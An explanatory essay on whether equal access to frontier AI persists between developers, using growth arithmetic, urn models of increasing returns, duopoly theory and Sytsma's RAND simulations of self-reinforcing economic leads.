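# Whether equal access to frontier AI lasts without repeated intervention

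## What equal access means and how a gap is measured

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached. The frontier keeps advancing, and few companies can keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Equal access to frontier AI would mean that several developers had the same means of building such models, or the same right to use them. Whether that equality would last is a separate question from how to achieve it, because developers who start out equal then spend, hire and make discoveries at different rates.

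### Compute, model access and capability

Training a model has two main stages. During pre-training, a developer runs very large amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers. After training, each request to the model takes further calculation, called inference.

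All of this uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Ten thousand of them running at that speed for ten weeks would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations.

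Developers can have equal compute, equal permission to use a model, or equal capability, and equality in one does not guarantee equality in another. Suppose developers A and B each receive enough chips for 10^26 operations of training. A's researchers know a secret training method that needs half the operations for the same result, so A can train a model that B would need twice the chips to match. Developer C has no chips but pays to use A's model. C can draft a contract or fix a software bug as well as A can, but it cannot train the model's successor, and it loses access if A stops selling it.

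Whether developers have equal compute also depends on how they use it. A developer with many paying customers has to use some of its chips for inference, while a rival with the same number of chips and no customers can use them all for training. Even equal pre-training compute doesn't ensure equal capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used.

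Owners give different degrees of access to their models. Some sell access through an API, a connection over which customers send requests to a model on the owner's computers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the owner then keeps control of prices and safeguards, though some owners let customers partly retrain their own version of the model. Other owners publish the model's weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run and modify it, and nobody can recall the weights afterward.

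Developers can also gain capability without much compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can be far cheaper than reaching the same skill independently. Because the method needs an existing teacher, it helps followers get closer to the frontier but cannot by itself advance it. The number of models on sale is a poor measure of how equal access is. Several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

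### A fixed level and a moving frontier

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to cheaper hardware, which provides more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which get more performance from the same number of operations. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year (they call this the access effect), and a given sum of money buys more performance (the performance effect).

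The paper illustrates how the effects combine with a hypothetical large investor, mid-sized company and individual, each of whom spends a constant sum on training. "Capability X" appears above a certain level of performance. The large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time all three have X, the large investor's models can do much more, so the other two are still behind.

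Many ordinary users need only a fixed level of capability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A business that needed no more than GPT-3.5 came much closer to equal access in those two years without anyone allocating it anything. In chess, an older case, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026), so someone who only wants to beat human opponents has little use for a stronger engine.

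Developers are in a different position, because customers compare their models with the best available. In the extreme case, a developer with a tiny advantage wins the whole reward. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the best-performing model. Falling prices for last year's capability do little to help a developer competing under those conditions.

### Effective compute and the arithmetic of growth

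Counts of operations are hard to compare across years because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method does the same job with half the operations, its users' effective compute doubles on the same chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early statement of the idea, compared the operations used to train models in 2018 with the number that 2012 models would have needed to be scaled up to the same capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips would grow about 2.8-fold a year.

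Effective compute has defects that matter for comparing developers. Heim and Koessler judge it much harder to measure than plain training compute. It also applies a single multiplier, as if a better algorithm helped everyone in the same proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead lets the saving vary with the size of the training run, so a method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten in a very large run and by much less in a small one. Two developers using the same published method with different budgets would then benefit differently. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute does not separate progress that achieves existing capabilities with less compute from progress that extends the frontier.

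A modest difference in growth rate opens a gap between developers who start out equal. If two developers start with the same compute, and one increases it 3-fold a year while the other increases it 2.5-fold, the faster one has 1.2 times as much after one year and about 2.5 times as much (1.2^5) after five. In general, the ratio of their compute after t years is (g₁/g₂)^t, where g₁ and g₂ are their annual growth factors.

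Shared progress in chips and algorithms raises both developers' effective compute without changing the ratio between them. Fogelson and colleagues write the effective compute of a developer on a constant budget as C₀(g_a g_h)^t, where C₀ is the starting amount, g_a the yearly gain from algorithms and data, and g_h the yearly gain in operations per dollar. A frontier developer that also increases its spending by a factor g_i each year has C₀(g_i g_a g_h)^t. Dividing the second expression by the first leaves g_i^t.

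The 3-fold and 2.5-fold rates are illustrative, and real ones can differ by more. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If two developers started with equal compute and one grew at the higher rate and the other at the lower, the first would have 32 times as much as the second after five years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, but they could not do so indefinitely, because total chip production will constrain them more as their share grows.

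### Months, ratios and points on a test

The most familiar measure of a gap is the lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Analysts often estimate it by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model of October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities closed models had 6–7 months earlier. A gap can also be expressed as a ratio, such as twice the effective compute, or as a difference in test scores.

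Converting a lag into a ratio takes one further number, the doubling time. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every D months for leader and follower alike, and that the follower is L months behind. In L months the follower's level will multiply by 2^(L/D), and by the definition of a lag that brings it to the level the leader has today. The leader's present level is therefore 2^(L/D) times the follower's:

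ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

In another illustrative case, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and four times as capable if it doubles every two. More generally, if the lag stays constant, the ratio widens when progress speeds up and narrows when it slows. The formula also converts a ratio into a lag. In the example of 3-fold and 2.5-fold growth, the slower developer would need about two and a half months to reach the level its rival had at the end of the first year, and about twelve months to reach the level its rival had at the end of the fifth.

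A ratio also needs a label saying what it measures, because twice the compute does not make a model twice as good. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. At that rate, a model trained with twice the compute of another makes only about a tenth fewer errors.

Gaps in test scores behave differently again, because most tests are bounded measures, with a maximum score of 100%. Suppose the leader always makes half as many mistakes as the follower. When the follower scores 90%, the leader scores 95%, a gap of five points. When the follower reaches 99%, the leader is at 99.5%, and the gap is only half a point, although the leader still makes half as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on a bounded measure the gap must vanish in the long run even if the leader's compute grows exponentially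 faster, though it may widen first. On some unbounded measures, the gap never vanishes.

Which measure to trust depends on what someone wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible, so no model can improve for her beyond perfect accuracy. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks and sees no limit to how much models can improve at this. The same two models can therefore look nearly equal to the first engineer and far apart to the second.

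### Stable and unstable parity

Parity is the state in which the developers compared have equal access or equal capability. In most models of competition, equal developers stay equal forever if they suffer no shocks, since nothing favours one over another. Real developers suffer shocks, such as a failed training run, a late shipment of chips, or the loss of a good research team to a rival. Parity is stable if the developers return to it after a small shock, and unstable if the resulting gap grows.

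*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on competition between two economic blocs, expresses gaps as differences between logarithms, so that parity is zero. In the simplest model of this type, the gap x changes in proportion to its own size, dx/dt = λx, and so x(t) = x(0)e^(λt). If x(0) is zero, the gap stays at zero whatever the value of λ. If λ is −0.14 a year, which is Sytsma's example, the gap halves about every five years, so a 10% lead shrinks to about 5% after five years. If λ is +0.14, the gap doubles about every five years, and the 10% lead becomes about 21% after five years and 46% after ten. Sytsma's full model has several gaps that affect one another, so its stability conditions are longer.

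Under unstable parity, the lead itself makes the leader grow faster. A difference in growth rates alone is not enough. The gap between the developers growing 3-fold and 2.5-fold widened because the example gave them different rates from the start.

Some, including Marciniak, argue that gaps will grow even from an equal start, because compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next round of infrastructure. Others, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that gaps will close because each increase in compute adds less capability than the one before, until even developers who can expand exponentially faster have little advantage left.

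Whether parity is stable affects what it would take to keep developers equal. If it is stable, a one-time transfer of compute, money or access rights may be enough, provided it brings the developers close to parity. If parity is unstable, someone has to keep acting. One option is a recurring measure, which repeats the transfer or correction at intervals or whenever a gap passes a set size. Another is a standing rule, such as a duty to sell to all on equal terms, which is adopted once but has to be enforced continuously.

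The gap also depends on the form of access. A developer who receives a model's weights once can keep that level of capability indefinitely, but if the frontier doubles every four months and the developer doesn't improve the model, the frontier will be at eight times that level after a year. A standing right to buy API access can keep a developer at the frontier as long as the owner keeps releasing its best models and somebody enforces the right.

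## The case that equal starts drift apart

In the late nineteenth century, the economist Alfred Marshall studied competition between firms whose costs fall as they grow. He could show that one firm would end up with the market, but he could not say which, only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". W. Brian Arthur (1983) quotes this remark in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* as the unsolved problem behind his own work. Economists and mathematicians have since modelled three reasons why equal developers might not stay equal. Luck accumulates even when nothing reinforces it. Early luck can improve a developer's later chances. A lead can also change how hard the leader and its rivals compete.

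### Luck without feedback

Robert Gibrat, a French engineer, proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. If Gibrat's law holds, gaps in size open between firms even though large firms have no advantage over small ones in next year's percentage growth.

Suppose two developers start with equal compute. Their growth has the same average, but each developer's growth varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 30%, measured in logarithms. Logarithms turn a series of yearly multiplications into a sum, and the variances of independent terms in a sum add up:

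- variance of one developer's growth in one year: 0.30² = 0.09
- variance of the difference between the two: 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18
- variance of the difference after ten years: 10 × 0.18 = 1.8
- standard deviation after ten years: √1.8 ≈ 1.34
- ratio at one standard deviation: e^1.34 ≈ 3.8

A gap of one standard deviation is then 3.8 to one. About a third of such pairs would end up further apart than that, and half would be more than 2.5 to one apart. Shocks that affect both developers equally, such as a worldwide chip shortage, leave the ratio between them unchanged. If half of the yearly variance came from such shocks, a gap of one standard deviation would be about 2.6 to one.

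This kind of gap grows with the square root of time, so the typical ratio, 3.8 after ten years, takes forty years to reach its square, about 15. A developer that is behind by a factor of 3.8 after ten years has about one chance in six of being ahead after twenty. In the gap equation dx/dt = λx, this is the case where λ is zero and random shocks arrive every year. Only these shocks move the developers apart, but nothing systematically brings them back together, so equal compute in year one would not mean equal compute in year ten.

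### Luck that persists

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes Pólya's urn, the simplest model in which early luck affects later chances. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. In the market version, each new customer chooses between two products with probabilities proportional to the number of people who already own each.

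The red share settles at a value that differs from run to run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After a red first draw, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. By the same reasoning, after n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). One colour therefore ends up with more than two thirds of the balls in two runs out of three, and with more than nine tenths in one run out of five.

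Most of this happens early. The first draw moves the red share from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After that, leads neither grow nor shrink on average, so if a colour has 60% of the balls now, its long-run share will average 60% over many repetitions.

The final share varies much less when the urn starts with many balls. Pemantle gives the distribution for any starting numbers. With 100 balls of each colour instead of one, the final share falls between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs. If AI development works at all like this urn, equal starts are safer when the initial allocation is large compared with what developers add later. But frontier training compute is growing about 5-fold a year, so almost any initial allocation becomes small within a few years.

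### Returns that rise faster than share

Arthur's best-known result needs stronger feedback than Pólya's urn provides. In the version that Pemantle describes, a product with market share x attracts the next customer with probability

x^α / (x^α + (1 − x)^α)

When α is 1, this is Pólya's urn. When α is greater than 1, perhaps because of economies of scale, the leader's chance of gaining the next customer exceeds its share:

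| Current share | Chance of next customer, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% |

With α above 1, one product ends up with nearly the whole market, and early chance fluctuations decide which. Pemantle adds that a somewhat worse product can win this way. With α below 1, the leader's chance of making the next sale is always lower than its market share, so the shares return to equality. Pemantle reports the same dividing line in Khanin and Khanin's biological model, in which neurons compete to grow. Only one neuron keeps growing after some random time if α is above 1, while all of them tend towards the same length if it is below 1.

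The exponent α therefore determines whether parity is stable. Close to equality, a small lead in share multiplies by about 2^(α − 1) each time the total number of customers doubles. If α is 2, a one-point lead becomes a two-point lead after one doubling and a four-point lead after two. Here α − 1 corresponds to λ, with time measured in doublings of the market instead of years, so leads grow faster in a fast-growing market. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) extended the analysis to a wide class of such urns, where early random fluctuations again determine which of several possible outcomes occurs.

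A market can behave as if α were above 1 when customers simply copy a few earlier buyers. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) describes a market with two firms in which each new customer asks a few earlier buyers what they bought and chooses the more common product. If each customer asks three people, a product with a 60% share wins the next sale about 65% of the time. In the long run, one firm almost surely has a monopoly.

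Arthur reached a similar result in 1983 by modeling the choices of individual users. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive in random order, and each picks whichever benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve with adoption, and a big enough lead outweighs a user's preference. Suppose a lead of ten adopters is enough. Until one side has that lead, each arrival moves the gap up or down by one, as a coin toss would. Once A is ten ahead, every later user chooses A, including those who would have preferred B. On average, one technology gets ten ahead after only 100 adopters (10 × 10, from the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers). If adoption made the technologies worse instead, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, new users would choose whichever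 was behind and the market would split evenly.

Arthur describes policy to keep two such competitors level as being on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind will not re-establish it, while a large one will drive out the other. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he concludes that an economy can lock in to a path that is not necessarily efficient and that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change.

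The 1983 paper also shows that two technologies can avoid lock-in and share the market if both eventually stop improving with adoption. The model assumes that both technologies are open to everyone, that nobody sets prices strategically, and that users cannot delay their choice. Arthur notes that patented methods and trade secrets do not fit these assumptions. Frontier AI models mostly belong to companies that set prices strategically and keep secrets, so his result applies to them only by analogy.

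A small change to Pólya's urn brings equality back. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds many balls of the drawn colour and a few of the other. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, and even then the red share eventually converges to one half. This is a simple picture of spillover, where an advance by one developer also helps its rivals. But convergence can be very slow. With 1,000 balls to one, the average gap between the two colours' shares halves only when the number of balls in the urn has grown by a factor of more than 10^150. With four balls to one, it halves each time the number grows about 5.7-fold. Answering the case for drift therefore requires showing that spillover is large, not just that it exists.

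### Leads that change behaviour

Balls in an urn have no strategy. Companies do, and a company that is ahead may invest or price differently because it is ahead.

One reason is learning by doing, where a firm's costs fall as its total past output rises. This does not widen a lead by itself, and the lead lasts only if the leading firm keeps outselling its rival. Suppose each doubling of total output cuts costs by 20%, and firm A has made 200 units and firm B 100. A's costs are then 20% lower than B's. If each makes another 800, the totals are 1,000 and 900, and A's costs are only about 3% lower.

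*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance and Predatory Pricing*, a 1994 article by Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan, gives sufficient conditions for increasing dominance, in which the market leader on average gets further ahead. Their later *The Learning Curve, Predation and Antitrust* (1997) describes the 1994 model as a price-setting one. In the model, a sale is worth more than the profit on it, because it lowers the seller's future costs and denies the rival a chance to lower its own. Both firms therefore have a reason to cut prices, but the leader starts from lower costs.

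*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) models two firms that each decide how hard to work. A firm's effort makes the gap between them more likely to move in its favour, but doesn't guarantee it. The central finding is that the gap tends to move in the direction where the firms' combined payoff, profits minus the costs of effort, is greater.

An example with made-up profits helps explain why. Suppose two equal firms earn 3 each, while an unequal pair earns 9 and 1. If the laggard catches up, the leader loses 6 and the laggard gains only 2. The leader has more at stake, so it works harder and the gap tends to persist or grow. Now suppose equal firms earn 5 each, while an unequal pair earns 7 and 1. The leader has only 2 to lose and the laggard has 4 to gain, so the laggard works harder and the gap tends to close.

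Which example is closer to AI depends on whether customers see rival models as interchangeable. If they do, equal developers will undercut each other until neither earns much, and their combined profits would be higher if one were clearly ahead. If customers want different things from different models, equal rivals can both do well.

Leads can also grow when neither the budgets nor the combined payoffs favour the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two rivals with the same fixed research budget, each choosing between two research paths, one slightly more promising. If both choose the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap cannot change. That suits the leader, but a laggard who copies the leader never catches up, so the laggard more often takes the less promising path. If the paths succeed 50% and 45% of the time, and the leader takes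 the better one while the laggard takes the other, the gap widens with probability 0.275 (0.5 × 0.55) and narrows with probability 0.225 (0.5 × 0.45). The result applies when the paths are nearly equally good, since both firms would take a path that was much better. Cabral suspects that matters are more complicated with more than two rivals, as in frontier AI.

### The dispute over lock-in

Arthur's examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol engine. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to keep typing bars from jamming, and Arthur cites a report that August Dvorak's rival keyboard was 35% faster. The petrol engine gained a small lead over steam between 1896 and 1898. IIASA adds the VHS videotape format, which cornered the market although IIASA considers its rival, Beta, technologically better.

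Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of such stories. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the evidence on keyboards and found little reason to believe that the Dvorak layout was much better. They argued that the best-known trial in its favour had poor controls and links to Dvorak himself. In later work they separated harmless cases, where history matters but nobody could have known or done better, from harmful ones, where people stay with a worse option though a better one is known and feasible. They thought harmful cases were rare because the owner of a better product stands to profit from a switch and can pay for it, for instance through low introductory prices or compatibility with the old product.

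This is a serious objection to Arthur's best-known claim, that bad technologies win. It is a weaker objection to the claim that equal competitors drift apart. If the best of five AI developers took the whole market on merit, there would be no lock-in for Liebowitz and Margolis to dispute, but the other four would still be shut out. Their argument about owners who pay for a switch is more relevant because it applies to any well-funded follower with a good model. How much it helps depends on whether the follower can raise the money before it falls too far behind.

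When the same few companies keep winning, the natural explanations are that success breeds success or that those companies were better all along. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that records of success over time cannot distinguish between these explanations, because for every model based on talent there is a model based on feedback that predicts the same records, and vice versa. For example, a long series of draws from Pólya's urn looks exactly like a series of tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. So a widening gap between AI developers would not, by itself, be evidence of feedback. Showing feedback would take direct evidence about the mechanism, such as how a developer's growth changes after an accidental gain or loss of compute.

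### Laggards that try harder or leap ahead

In some models of rivalry, the gap between leader and laggard tends to shrink. Budd and colleagues found in simulations that the laggard may work harder than the leader even when all the other effects in their model favour the leader, because the pattern of effort costs and the movement of the gap can reinforce each other in either direction.

A leader may also have less reason to innovate, because a new product would replace one that already earns it money. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) summarises earlier work in which an established monopolist still innovates before its rivals if the outcome of research is certain. If the outcome is uncertain, the monopolist may make less effort than they do and keep earning from its existing product for as long as it can.

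In Brezis and colleagues' own theory, which concerns countries, technology usually improves gradually through experience. The leading country learns the most because it makes the most goods, so it pulls further ahead. Occasionally a new technology arrives that is worse at first than the leader's mature one but has more room to improve. Firms in the leading country would lose money by switching because they pay high wages, but firms in the follower can afford to start. If wages in the leading country are 1.5 times as high, for example, the new technology is profitable in the follower once it is two thirds as productive as the leader's old one. The follower then gains experience with the new technology and overtakes the leader. Brezis and colleagues use this to explain why the eighteenth-century Dutch, rich from shipping and banking, left cotton spinning to the poorer English. They also thought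 in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japan's economy stalled.

They list four conditions for leapfrogging:

- wage costs differ greatly between leader and challenger
- the new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers
- experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one
- the new technology is eventually much better

The second and fourth conditions could well hold for AI, if a new kind of model started out weaker than today's but had more potential. The other two are harder to satisfy. Developers in the same country hire from the same pool of researchers, so the leader doesn't pay much higher wages than its rivals. And much of what a leader has built up, above all chips and money, stays useful if the methods change.

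The theory also assumes that experience spreads to all firms within a country, so no single firm gains by adopting the new technology early to learn from it. But an AI company keeps much of what it learns, so it can fund an unproven method for years in the expectation of profiting later, and a rich company can fund several. AI developers could still leapfrog one another, but this theory gives less reason to expect it between companies than between countries.

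### How the argument carries over to AI

People who expect AI developers to drift apart usually point to revenue, user data, talent and chips. Marciniak and *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) together cover all four, but neither work is neutral evidence of how strong these effects are. Marciniak's is a narrative review. *Beyond Monoliths* is a position paper in favour of systems that route each request to a suitable model, and several of its authors work at Martian, a company in that business.

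In the reinvestment loop, sales pay for more compute, which helps a developer win more sales. In Arthur's urn model, this makes parity unstable only if α is above 1, meaning that a developer with 60% of the compute wins more than 60% of the new revenue. Fixed costs push α up, since training a model costs the same however many customers it has. Quirke and colleagues add that users prefer a single assistant that does everything, which makes it hard for a smaller developer to sell a model that is better in one field. They also report that leading companies expect the developer of the most capable general model to capture most of the market. Arthur thought it likely that expectations with very little basis could become self-fulfilling when the value of a choice depends on what others choose later. For example, investors who believe that only one or two developers will survive have a reason to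 fund only those.

User data is the nearest thing in AI to learning by doing. Marciniak describes companies that place their models in their own office software, search engines or operating systems and use the resulting data to improve later products. Customers who have adapted their workflows, security processes and staff skills to one provider also find it hard to leave, which helps the leader keep the sales it learns from. But as in the example of the 200 and 100 units, the advantage shrinks if rivals keep selling and each addition to the data improves the product less.

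The movement of talent can widen or narrow the gap between a leader and its followers. A researcher who moves from a follower to the leader widens it on both sides, because one team loses what the other gains, and researchers have an obvious reason to go where there is the most compute. Quirke and colleagues list intense competition for talent among the causes of concentration. But researchers who leave a leader take their knowledge with them, which is the kind of spillover that restores equality in Friedman's urn. AI systems that do AI research could weaken this spillover if they replaced researchers who might otherwise move.

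Chips are different because two developers cannot use the same ones at the same time. Marciniak observes that firms that can finance large projects themselves can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. Suppose chipmakers can produce 100 units a year and one developer, after a good first year, reserves 60 a year for the next three years. A rival that raises just as much money a year later can buy at most 40 a year, unless the leader resells some or production expands. A temporary difference in income then becomes a three-year difference in compute, and a grant to the rival would not remove it.

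## A model of when a lead in AI grows and when it fades

Revenue, user data and chips can help a leader pull ahead while its knowledge leaks to rivals, so the outcome depends on the combined strength of these effects. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND report by Sytsma that uses the simple gap equation dx/dt = λx, also contains a full model of how they interact. The model follows two economic blocs, which could be single countries, through a future with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a person can. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up, which corresponds mathematically to unstable parity.

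### The gaps and what drives them

Both blocs produce the same good with capital, human workers and AI. The model tracks four gaps between leader and follower, measured in logarithms as before:

- technology (T): how much each unit of labour produces, human or AI
- deployment (D): how much AI labour the bloc adds to its human workforce
- hardware (H): the chips, data centres and electricity available for running AI
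- capital (K): all other productive assets per person

When hardware is plentiful, these give the gap in income, Y:

Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

The 0.3 is the usual share of income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose T and D are both 0.2. Before investors respond, K is zero, so Y is 0.28 and the leader's income is 1.32 times the follower's. Investors then build up capital where it has become more productive until K equals T + D, which raises Y to 0.4 and the income ratio to 1.49. This happens at once in the fast-capital version of the model, but in the slow version K closes only 7 to 12% of its distance from Y each year.

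Three equations describe how the other gaps change:

dT/dt = φ + λ_T T + β min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ_D D − τ max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ_H H

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent head starts caused by factors outside the model, such as a better research base or lighter regulation. These head starts last for a set time and then fade.

Each of the three λ terms is a self-feedback, meaning the effect of a gap on its own growth. A technology gap shrinks by itself if the follower can copy the leader (λ_T below zero), and grows if better AI speeds up AI development (λ_T above zero). A deployment gap tends to shrink as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower adopts what works. A hardware gap tends to shrink as the follower builds its own chip factories and data centres.

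The remaining terms connect the gaps. β is learning by doing, the improvement in technology that comes from using AI widely. It multiplies the smaller of D and H because a bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. ρ is the reverse effect, in which better AI has more uses. μ is the rate at which higher income turns into more hardware. τ slows deployment when the leader is further ahead in deployment than in hardware, which is how the model defines scarce hardware.

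### Plentiful hardware

Once the head starts have ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, T and D depend only on each other:

dT/dt = λ_T T + βD

dD/dt = ρT + λ_D D

To find out whether the gaps grow, look for a combination in which both change at the same rate, g. Then gT = λ_T T + βD and gD = ρT + λ_D D, or:

(g − λ_T)T = βD

(g − λ_D)D = ρT

Multiplying these together cancels T and D:

(g − λ_T)(g − λ_D) = βρ

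This is a quadratic equation with two solutions for g. Their sum is λ_T + λ_D and their product is λ_T λ_D − βρ. Parity is stable if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

λ_T + λ_D < 0

λ_T λ_D > βρ

So the self-feedbacks must sum to less than zero, and their product must exceed the product of the two cross-feedbacks, β and ρ.

Suppose both self-feedbacks are −0.2 a year. Without cross-feedback, each gap would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are equal and the two gaps start out equal, each gap changes at a rate of β − 0.2 a year. When β and ρ are 0.1, the gaps shrink at 10% a year and halve in about seven years. At 0.2, they stay constant. At 0.3, they grow at 10% a year and double in about seven years. The follower copies the leader's technology equally well in all three cases. Sytsma calls the unstable case, in which the gaps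 grow, a development flywheel.

The cross-feedbacks affect stability only through their product. With β at 0.8 and ρ at 0.05, parity is again on the boundary, since 0.8 × 0.05 is also 0.04. So even very strong learning by doing does little to help a leader if better technology hardly increases the use of its AI.

Because β and ρ are never negative, the second condition holds only if λ_T and λ_D have the same sign, and the first condition then requires both to be negative. So if the technology gap reinforces itself even slightly, parity cannot be stable, however quickly the deployment gap decays.

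Slow capital doesn't change these results while hardware is plentiful, because the capital gap K follows the other gaps without affecting them. Slow capital delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop it.

### Scarce hardware and the reinvestment loop

When hardware is scarce, a bloc can only use as much AI as its hardware will run, so H takes the place of D in the equations for technology and income. With fast capital, Y is then T + H, and the system becomes:

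dT/dt = λ_T T + βH

dH/dt = μT + (λ_H + μ)H

This has the same form as before, with λ_H + μ as the second self-feedback and μ as the second cross-feedback. Parity is therefore unstable if

βμ > λ_T(λ_H + μ)

This model formalizes the reinvestment loop, with learning by doing linking hardware back to better technology. Reinvestment counts twice because a hardware lead also brings in income, which slows the lead's decay.

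If λ_T and λ_H are both −0.2 and β is 0.3, parity becomes unstable when μ exceeds 0.08. Sytsma equates μ values from 0.003 to 0.1 with a bloc spending 0.3% to 10% of its GDP on AI infrastructure each year, so 0.08 would mean about 8%. In late 2025, the world was spending around $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, or about 0.4% of world output. Even with β at 1, the highest value in the simulations, the threshold would be about 3.3% of GDP. A company, though, can put most of its revenue into compute and borrow more.

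The loop is also slow. Even with μ at 0.1, the top of the range, the gap in this example doubles about every 23 years, compared with seven years for the flywheel with the same learning by doing.

Scarce hardware can even make parity stable. In a scenario that Sytsma calls the stable gap, all three self-feedbacks are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the gap would double about every five years. With scarce hardware, the gap shrinks because βμ (0.01) is less than λ_T(λ_H + μ) (0.015), but it takes about 32 years to halve. On a twenty-year chart, the lead appears neither to grow nor to fade.

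### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value uniformly at random from a range. Each run covers twenty years.

| Parameter | Range (per year) | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Technology self-feedback, λ_T | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates of automated AI research |
| Deployment self-feedback, λ_D | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
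| Hardware self-feedback, λ_H | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning by doing, β | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Technology to deployment, ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Income to hardware, μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Shares of GDP |
| Hardware brake, τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

The leader also gets a head start in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The strength of the head start in each area varies from 0 to 1 a year. A strength of 0.5 would put the leader about 65% ahead after a year.

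Sytsma sorts the runs into three groups: those where parity is stable, those where it is unstable but the income gap stays below a hundredfold, and those where the gap reaches a hundredfold within twenty years. If incomes start equal, a hundredfold gap in twenty years would require a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year throughout.

| Head start | Capital | Converging | Diverging, below hundredfold | Hundredfold |
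|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

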